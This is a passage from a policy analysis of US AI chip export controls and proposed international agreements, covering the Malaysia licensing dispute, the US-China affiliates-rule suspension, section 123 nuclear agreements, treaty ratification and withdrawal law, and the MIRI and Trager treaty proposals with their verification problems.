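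BIS probably did not break the agreement, even if it was in force. Malaysia had promised to support American controls, but the United States had not promised to exempt Malaysia from them. Malaysia could fairly complain about bad faith, since it had also begun requiring permits in July 2025 for anyone re-exporting advanced American chips. But that complaint is political, and the agreement gives Malaysia no vote on BIS rules.

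The first official response was cooperative. Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the US AI chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how data centres that serve third parties would be treated, while Malaysia investigated alleged re-exports (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026).

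On December 1, Anwar told parliament that Malaysia would accept a rule requiring American companies that make chips there to export them only to the United States. But he said Malaysia would not let Washington stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. He had raised the matter with Trump in Manila, and negotiations were continuing, as The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports.

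Anwar's answer was mostly about chips that factories in Malaysia export, but the BIS rule restricts chips that Malaysian data centres import. His refusal could also conflict with the 2025 promise about supplying what US controls block, depending on whether a Chinese-owned factory in Malaysia counts as a Malaysian company.

The agreement could still matter to Washington. BIS can penalise a Malaysian company for misusing an American chip, but it cannot make Malaysia inspect the company's warehouse or change Malaysian law. The United States needs the Malaysian government's help for that, and now has to ask for it after imposing a control Malaysia did not want.

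### The affiliates rule: a bargain renewed two months at a time

On October 30, 2025, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend for a year the new American rule on subsidiaries of listed companies and China's October controls on rare earths. China also agreed to buy American soybeans, and the United States agreed to lower some tariffs. The governments published separate accounts of the deal but no joint signed text.

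The bargain has survived its first deadline, though on shorter terms. Officials held an eighth round of trade talks in New York and Washington from September 20 to 23, 2026, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). In November the United States extended its suspension to January 10, 2027, and China extended its own by about two months. Besides the rare earth rules, the Chinese extensions cover:

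- a ban on selling goods with civilian and military uses to 16 American entities, though Chinese exporters must still apply for permission, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026)
- measures against 11 companies on China's "unreliable entity list", which restricts foreign companies' business with China
- the ban on exporting certain minerals to the United States, which also applies to superhard materials and comes with stricter checks on graphite, according to Xinhua

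Chinese officials openly linked the measures on American companies to the September talks. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not mention China in its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). It cited its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and said it had not considered the comments already submitted on the affiliates rule.

The bargain looks like a political commitment. If China restored its mineral controls, the United States could reimpose the affiliates rule the same week, and neither side would have to go to court. The threat of retaliation may therefore enforce the bargain better than making it legally binding would. That threat works only while each side has something the other needs, so it helps China more than Malaysia.

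The Case-Zablocki Act may not cover an unwritten understanding of this kind. It requires the government to write down oral international agreements, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it appears not to require the same for oral political commitments. A senior member of either foreign affairs committee could ask for the terms, but the State Department could answer that no text exists.

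Warren argued in September 2026 that Congress should set AI export policy by legislation and not leave it to talks with Beijing. Senate Minority Leader Charles Schumer called Trump the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". The White House replied that it had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", according to Roll Call. The suspension leaves a gap in American controls, but without it American manufacturers might have lost materials they could not quickly replace. Two-month extensions make both problems harder to plan for. A seller that signs a contract in December with a listed company's subsidiary does not know whether it will need a licence to deliver in late January.

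### Nuclear cooperation: conditions first

By contrast, Congress generally bars American companies from exporting reactors or nuclear fuel to a country until that country has signed a cooperation agreement that meets the conditions in section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. These agreements are binding, and more than 20 are in force.

The law sets nine conditions. The other country must guarantee that it will not use what it receives for explosives or any military purpose, and must keep it physically secure. It needs American consent before it passes material to anyone else, enriches it or reprocesses it. Most countries must also accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. If the country tests a nuclear explosive or ends its inspection agreement, the United States can demand the return of the equipment and material it supplied.

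The president sends each agreement to Congress with an assessment of the risk that it could help spread nuclear weapons. An agreement that meets all nine conditions can take effect after 90 days of continuous session unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which the president can veto. If the president wants to exempt a country from a condition, the agreement takes effect only if both houses of Congress vote for it.

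In 2006, Congress passed a special law to let the United States negotiate a nuclear cooperation agreement with India, which did not accept inspection of all its nuclear sites. Congress approved the agreement in 2008. It also required the president to certify several facts about China's conduct before a 1985 nuclear cooperation agreement with China could go ahead, and no president did so until 1998.

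In 2009 the UAE signed a section 123 nuclear agreement in which it renounced enrichment and reprocessing, and Congress had the text for months before it took effect. In 2026 BIS allowed AI chips to be exported to the UAE without a licence, under a framework whose text the public has not seen. Saudi Arabia offers an even closer comparison. During the crown prince's November 2025 visit, the two governments also announced that they had finished negotiating a civil nuclear agreement, which had to go to Congress, although the chip approvals did not.

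#### The case for copying it

A similar law for AI could bar exports of more than a set amount of computing power to a country until it had signed a published agreement. The conditions could include American inspection of data centres, consent before anyone resells the chips, and limits on remote access by companies from countries under a US arms embargo. If the country broke the terms, the United States could stop further shipments and software support.

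Such a law would protect the partner as well. Malaysia would have known what it was getting for its cooperation, and BIS could have tightened access only for a reason the agreement recognised. Common conditions would also make it harder for one government to demand looser terms because its neighbour had received them. The 2009 agreement with the UAE provides for this kind of demand by letting the UAE ask for new terms if another Middle Eastern country gets a better deal.

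Congress has already adapted the method to digital services. Under the CLOUD Act, officials must certify that a foreign government meets standards for privacy and the rule of law before a data-sharing agreement can take effect. Congress then has 180 days to object. The United States has made such agreements with Britain and Australia.

#### The case against

Nuclear safeguards depend on international inspectors, who can measure uranium and visit a limited number of known sites. No comparable inspection service exists for chips, although BIS has an export control officer in the UAE. Counting chips would not show how customers use them. Until someone can verify conditions on chips and their use, a binding agreement may improve security less than it appears to.

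The process is also slow. Negotiations often take years, and the review can last much longer than 90 calendar days because the count includes only days when Congress is in continuous session. Delay matters more for AI chips, which fall far behind the newest ones within a few years, than for reactors, which run for decades. A foreign buyer that had to wait for an agreement might turn to Chinese suppliers, a risk that critics also saw in the AI Diffusion Rule. Binding promises would also make it harder for the United States to respond if it discovered a new smuggling route.

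An AI law modeled on section 123 would also give Congress less control than it might appear to. Congress has never blocked a section 123 agreement by a resolution of disapproval. The limits on those agreements come from the conditions written into the statute, so an AI law with vague conditions would mostly add delay.

These objections are strong against requiring an agreement for every country that buys AI chips, but weaker for a few very large deals. A data center campus of several gigawatts takes years to build, so a review of several months need not delay it much, and its operator needs American chips and support for as long as it keeps expanding. For projects of that size, Congress could require a published agreement with a short list of conditions that inspectors can check, such as who owns the site, where the chips are and whether the operator keeps records of its customers. Congress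 could let the agreement expire after five years, when most of the original chips will be out of date.

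## What would a treaty on access to AI add?

Unlike export controls, a treaty could bind other governments to restrict the same chips and models, and give the United States a right to inspect data centres on their territory. In return, the United States would have to accept limits and inspections itself. No treaty in force governs who may obtain AI chips or models, so the best evidence comes from treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

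### How a treaty becomes American law

The president or a representative negotiates and signs the treaty, but signing alone usually does not bind the country. The president then sends the text to the Senate, where the Foreign Relations Committee can study it or leave it for years without acting. If it reaches a vote, two thirds of the senators present must approve it. They may attach reservations, which change what the United States promises, or statements of how they interpret the text. The president then decides whether to ratify. If the treaty does not take effect in American courts by itself, both houses of Congress must also pass a statute.

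The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons, went through every step. The United States signed it in January 1993. The Senate approved it in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions. One condition barred international inspectors from sending samples they collected in the United States to foreign laboratories. President Bill Clinton ratified the convention the next day, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. The act set rules for inspecting chemical companies and made it a federal crime for anyone to use or possess a chemical weapon.

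Congress also weakened the inspections. Under the convention, a member can request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The host cannot refuse, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a set of case studies of five security agreements. Yet the implementing act lets the president refuse any inspection in the United States that may threaten national security. A president who did so could breach the convention while obeying American law. Congress could easily add the same exception to an AI treaty for data centres that do military work.

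Federal prosecutors used the criminal part of the act to charge Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, with using a chemical weapon. Bond had learned that her husband was the father of her friend's unborn child. She spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. A judge sentenced Bond to six years in prison.

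All nine justices ruled for her in *Bond v. United States* (2014). Six held that the act did not cover what she had done, because Congress had not clearly shown that it meant to make a local assault a federal weapons crime. The other three thought that the act did cover it and that Congress had exceeded its powers. Bond had also asked the court to limit *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), which allows Congress to carry out a treaty by passing laws it might otherwise have no power to pass. The majority did not revisit that decision.

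For AI, the majority's way of reading the act matters more than the limits of the treaty power, because Congress can regulate trade in chips and cloud services without a treaty. If Congress copied a very broad definition of AI from a treaty, the definition might cover a spelling checker, and a judge might narrow it in ways Congress did not expect.

Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act, only a treaty or an act of Congress can commit the United States to a militarily significant limit on its forces or armaments. A president might prefer to avoid the Senate, but could not accept such a limit by executive agreement alone. President Richard Nixon therefore asked both houses of Congress to approve his 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on missile launchers. The rule would not cover a promise to sell chips, but it probably would cover a limit on the models that the Pentagon may train.

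### How a president can leave a treaty

The Constitution sets out how the United States enters a treaty but not how it leaves one. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, which either side could do on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, arguing that Carter needed the consent of the Senate or of Congress.

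The Supreme Court ordered the dismissal of *Goldwater v. Carter* in 1979 without hearing argument. Four justices considered withdrawal from the treaty a political question that judges should not decide. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case came too early, because Congress had not formally opposed Carter. Only Justice William Brennan would have ruled for Carter on the merits, so the court never held that presidents can withdraw from treaties without Congress.

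Presidents have withdrawn from treaties without Congress's approval. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and a judge dismissed a lawsuit by 32 members of the House challenging the withdrawal. Donald Trump left a treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. In 2020 he gave notice of leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, without first giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required.

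In December 2023 Congress prohibited the president from withdrawing the United States from NATO without the approval of two thirds of the senators present or a new act of Congress. No court has tested that law. Congress could attach a similar limit to an AI treaty.

Even without such a limit, a president who withdrew the United States from the treaty could not repeal the statute that implemented it. If the statute required the Commerce Department to refuse chip licences for countries outside the treaty, Commerce would have to keep refusing them, unless Congress had made the statute conditional on American membership.

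### What governments have agreed so far

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius. Countries that join the treaty must keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including by adopting measures on transparency and accountability and setting up independent oversight. Each country can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles directly to private companies or address the risks in another way.

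The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI does not regulate who may buy chips, rent computing power or use a model. It also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use. Members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, which Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls a "blanket exemption". That is slightly too strong, because the exemption is given on the understanding that these activities will still comply with international law. But chip controls are mostly about security, so the treaty would have little effect on them even if it mentioned chips.

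Twenty countries and the European Union had signed the convention by October 23, 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They include the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU has ratified it, on May 15, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) lists no further ratification in early November.

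The treaty enters into force at least three months after five ratifications, including three by Council of Europe members. The EU has ratified but is not a member, so at least three of the next four ratifications would have to come from members. If those four came in mid-December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on April 1, 2027. A party could later withdraw on about three months' notice.

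On November 9, 2026, six governments and ten companies endorsed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Canada, France, Bahrain, Finland, Norway and the Netherlands (Nichols, 2026, *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*), and the companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms for their models and that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks effective enforcement.

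CeSIA has a point, since the Paris Call supports outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) is labelled a "diplomatic statement", which fits a political commitment.

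Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported. His term ends on December 31, so his successor will have to pursue the idea.

### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the best-known treaty that gives countries access to a technology in return for limits on its use. Its members made different promises:

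- The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 and could keep them. They promised not to give such weapons to anyone or help other countries build them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.
- All other members gave up nuclear weapons and agreed to international inspections. In exchange, they gained a right to share in peaceful nuclear technology.
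- No member may supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless inspections will cover the material.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. A country declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors then compare its records with what they find, measure samples, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in the early 1990s, the IAEA developed an additional agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. It applies only to countries that separately accept it.

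IAEA inspectors cannot punish countries, but the agency's board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Each of the council's five permanent members, the same five countries that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, can veto such action.

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963. The treaty is probably part of the reason, but American promises to defend allies also gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build their own weapons.

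Iran's case shows how much inspectors depend on other sources. Wasil and colleagues recount that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002. Inspectors then found violations, and years of sanctions led to a 2015 deal that limited the programme. The United States left that deal in 2018 while IAEA reports still showed Iran complying, and Iran later reduced its compliance. Inspectors could detect violations and check compliance, but they could not preserve the deal once the United States stopped providing the benefits it had promised.

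### Three things an AI treaty could control

Baker (2024), in *International law and advanced AI*, writes that a binding agreement could ban harmful uses of AI, regulate how developers train and test powerful models, or control computing power. A ban on harmful uses, such as certain kinds of surveillance, would not prevent a permitted system from malfunctioning. Of the inputs needed for AI, Baker considers computing power the most practical to control, because governments can count, track and withhold chips, while data and algorithms are much easier to copy.

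Two detailed proposals use chips in different ways. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, wants to stop governments and companies from building superintelligent AI. Scholars led by the political scientist Robert Trager would let development continue in countries with adequate regulation.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote MIRI's draft. They define superintelligence for the treaty's purposes as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, the draft limits training by the number of calculations it uses:

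- Below 10^22 operations, developers need no approval.
- From 10^22 to 10^24, they need approval and monitoring, and may use only listed methods.
- Above 10^24, training is illegal.
- Further training of a model that existed before the treaty is illegal above 10^23.

These limits are strict. The proposed ban would start at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold at which the AI Diffusion Rule controlled model weights. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so nobody could legally train a similar model from scratch in the same way. People could keep using existing models.

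#### Finding and gathering the chips

Owners would have to keep any group of linked chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running constantly at their full 16-bit speed, they would take about two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a small owner could not easily break the main limit. Measured by total processing performance, the cutoff is about one forty-seventh of the threshold in the US rule on remote access.

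Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They would also track every new chip from the factory. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips so they could tell whether an owner was training a model or only running one. Tamper-resistant devices in the chips might later replace some inspections.

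The draft also bans some AI research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the calculations needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, so after four years a developer would need only one eighty-first as many. A treaty that controlled only chips would therefore have to keep lowering its limits until it covered home computers. Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. But they think so few people have the necessary skills, thousands or tens of thousands, that interviews and whistleblower programmes could detect violations.

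#### Who decides and who enforces

The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could act only if both agreed. A technical body would run the inspections and propose changes to the limits. In an emergency, its director could immediately change the limits for up to 30 days.

That power would need help from Congress to work in the United States. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce a decision that members of a treaty on the ozone layer had made after the Senate approved the treaty. Congress could avoid this problem by authorising the Commerce Department to write the technical body's changes into American regulations.

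Non-members could not own or operate, without supervision, AI chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence. Members would withhold chips and chipmaking equipment from them, much as US export controls now do to selected countries. If a country or company still tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then take other action to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues consider creating one superintelligence as dangerous as a nuclear war, so they do not accept holdouts like those tolerated under the NPT.

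The draft would require much more of the leading powers than the NPT did. The United States and China would both have to stop advancing their AI, possibly for decades, whereas the NPT let the five nuclear powers keep their weapons. The writers acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections might expose secrets and that the world would go without some of AI's benefits.

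Whether those costs are reasonable depends mostly on how likely disaster is. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more if AI outperformed people at every task. They argue that governments accept no such risk from any other technology. In 2023 Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, called the risk of extinction probably "quite small", according to CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* Anyone who shares that view has little reason to support a long halt, though the draft's chip tracking could still help enforce ordinary export controls.

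### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Member governments would agree on minimum safety standards, and each would enforce them through its own regulator. The organisation would check whether each regulator was doing its job.

Certified countries could refuse to sell AI chips and other specialised hardware to a country without a certificate, and could ban imports of goods made with that country's AI. The organisation could require members to write these restrictions into their own laws as a condition of certification. The restrictions would then apply unless governments agreed to waive them, whereas under most treaties governments have to agree before a violator is punished.

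Civil aviation works in a similar way. In May 2021 the United States found that Mexico's regulator did not meet international safety standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to American cities. Mexico changed its law and regained its full safety rating in September 2023. The restriction worked because Mexico's airlines needed the American market, and most countries need American chips at least as much.

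The chip half of the scheme would fit easily into existing US law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could start by making certification a condition of its licence policy, because the Export Control Reform Act already lets it set different rules for different countries. A treaty would oblige other suppliers to do the same, and could stop BIS from refusing chips to a certified country for unrelated reasons.

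The import half looks much harder. A customs officer inspecting shoes from Brazil can't tell whether the company that made them used an uncertified AI model for tasks such as designing the shoes or answering email. The rule might work for AI services and a few products, such as cars with self-driving software, but a ban on everything made with uncertified AI would be close to a ban on all trade with the country.

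The proposal leaves out military AI. Trager and colleagues expect progress on military rules to be slow, and hope that civilian rules will provide practice for them. Excluding military AI makes the scheme easier to accept, but a government could move a dangerous project into its defence ministry to escape the rules.

### Can inspectors verify the rules?

Wasil and colleagues conclude that strong inspection powers were vital to the nuclear and chemical agreements. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

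AI chips are in some ways easier to inspect than germs, because they come from a few factories and the large data centres that use them need a lot of electricity. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted close monitoring under START I, a 1991 nuclear treaty. Each side could keep inspectors outside certain of the other's missile factories around the clock, and the inspectors could check every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item that the treaty limited.

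But the MIRI draft's limits make its inspectors' job harder, because a company could hide enough chips to reach them in an ordinary building. At half their top 16-bit speed, about 260 H100s could perform 10^24 operations in 90 days. The middle estimate for smuggling into China in 2024 is 140,000 chips, which would be enough for more than 500 such groups if all of them were H100s. One hidden group would probably not produce a dangerous model today, since developers have already trained far larger ones. The risk grows if algorithms keep improving, which is another reason the draft bans research.

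Inspectors also have to see what a chip is doing without learning military or commercial secrets. The United States rejected a plan to verify the Biological Weapons Convention partly to protect its companies' information. Trager and colleagues would reduce this problem by leaving inspections of companies to national regulators. Other countries would then have to trust those regulators, but Washington is unlikely to trust a Chinese regulator's report on a Chinese laboratory. MIRI's draft gives outsiders more access because it is designed for two governments that distrust each other.

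The draft leaves a further gap by focusing on training. It warns that if a model can already do much of the work of AI research, governments must also control how people use it. Leading developers are giving AI a growing share of their research, so a treaty negotiated in 2027 would probably need those more intrusive controls.

### Would the United States and China agree?

Scher and colleagues say that the political will does not exist. Trager told CyberScoop in 2023 that he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology they considered very important for their security and could not replace with another weapon. Arms treaties have also proved fragile. Russia stopped inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, in August 2022 and suspended its participation six months later because of Western support for Ukraine. The treaty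 expired in February 2026.

The Senate is another obstacle, because 34 senators can block a treaty if all 100 vote. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, partly because opponents doubted that inspectors could detect small explosions. An AI treaty would face similar doubts about whether inspectors could detect small groups of chips. It would also need support from senators in both parties, many of whom want to keep chips from China rather than share decisions with it.

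China has shown some interest in international rules. It signed a 2023 declaration in Britain that acknowledged serious risks from advanced AI, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. But supporting talks is easier than joining a treaty that would require China to admit foreign inspectors and accept a limit while American companies still had far more computing power.

A less ambitious treaty could avoid part of this problem. For example, the two governments might agree to keep powerful model weights from terrorists without giving up their own models. The NPT began with a similar shared interest, since Washington and Moscow both wanted fewer nuclear powers. MIRI also suggests starting with exchanges of information and adding limits as trust grows. That path is more realistic than signing the whole draft at once, but it might not lead to the halt MIRI considers necessary.

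### Can a treaty move fast enough?

Baker notes that governments took more than ten years to get from the first UN discussions of nuclear supervision to an agreed statute for the IAEA. The United States took more than four years to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention after signing it. If algorithms improve threefold each year, any limit on training set at the start of such a process will be badly out of date by the end.

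Treaty drafters can deal with part of this by putting principles in the treaty and numbers in an annex that is easier to change. Under the NPT, each country works out the details of inspections with the IAEA. A small group of countries can also begin before everyone is ready. Baker points to a 1990 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The two countries pledged to work towards a global ban, and negotiators finished the Chemical Weapons Convention two years later.

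Trager and colleagues propose a summit at which governments would set a goal of designing the new organisation within six months. A few allies that already regulate AI might be able to do that, but an agreement among them would leave out China and would mostly repeat what they could do with their own export laws.

### What would countries without chips get?

The NPT permanently divided countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967, and India refused to join partly because it considered this unfair. An AI treaty could make a similar gap permanent. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would hold vetoes and most of the chips, while Nigeria would accept the same limits without having built a leading model.

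Wasil and colleagues found that older institutions dealt with this by sharing both power and benefits. The IAEA reserves 13 of the 35 seats on its board for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and all members elect the other 22 with regional balance in mind. Trager and colleagues would likewise give seats to countries without leading developers and offer poorer countries help monitoring companies.

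Baker suggests promising members access to the most advanced models for public services and economic development. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop in 2023 that he liked the idea of an agency to spread AI's benefits, but that it was not clear the market would fail to do so on its own. Countries need years of expert help to develop nuclear power, but anyone with an internet connection can use an AI model. Open-weight models weaken the offer further, because a government can download one without joining a treaty.

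Chips are a better incentive to join a treaty than models, because a government can't download chips and US rules now restrict who may buy them. Malaysia, whose companies need a US licence for advanced chips, might admit inspectors in return for a guaranteed supply. The United Arab Emirates' main AI companies already get chips without a licence, so the country would have less reason to join unless the United States made that access depend on the treaty.
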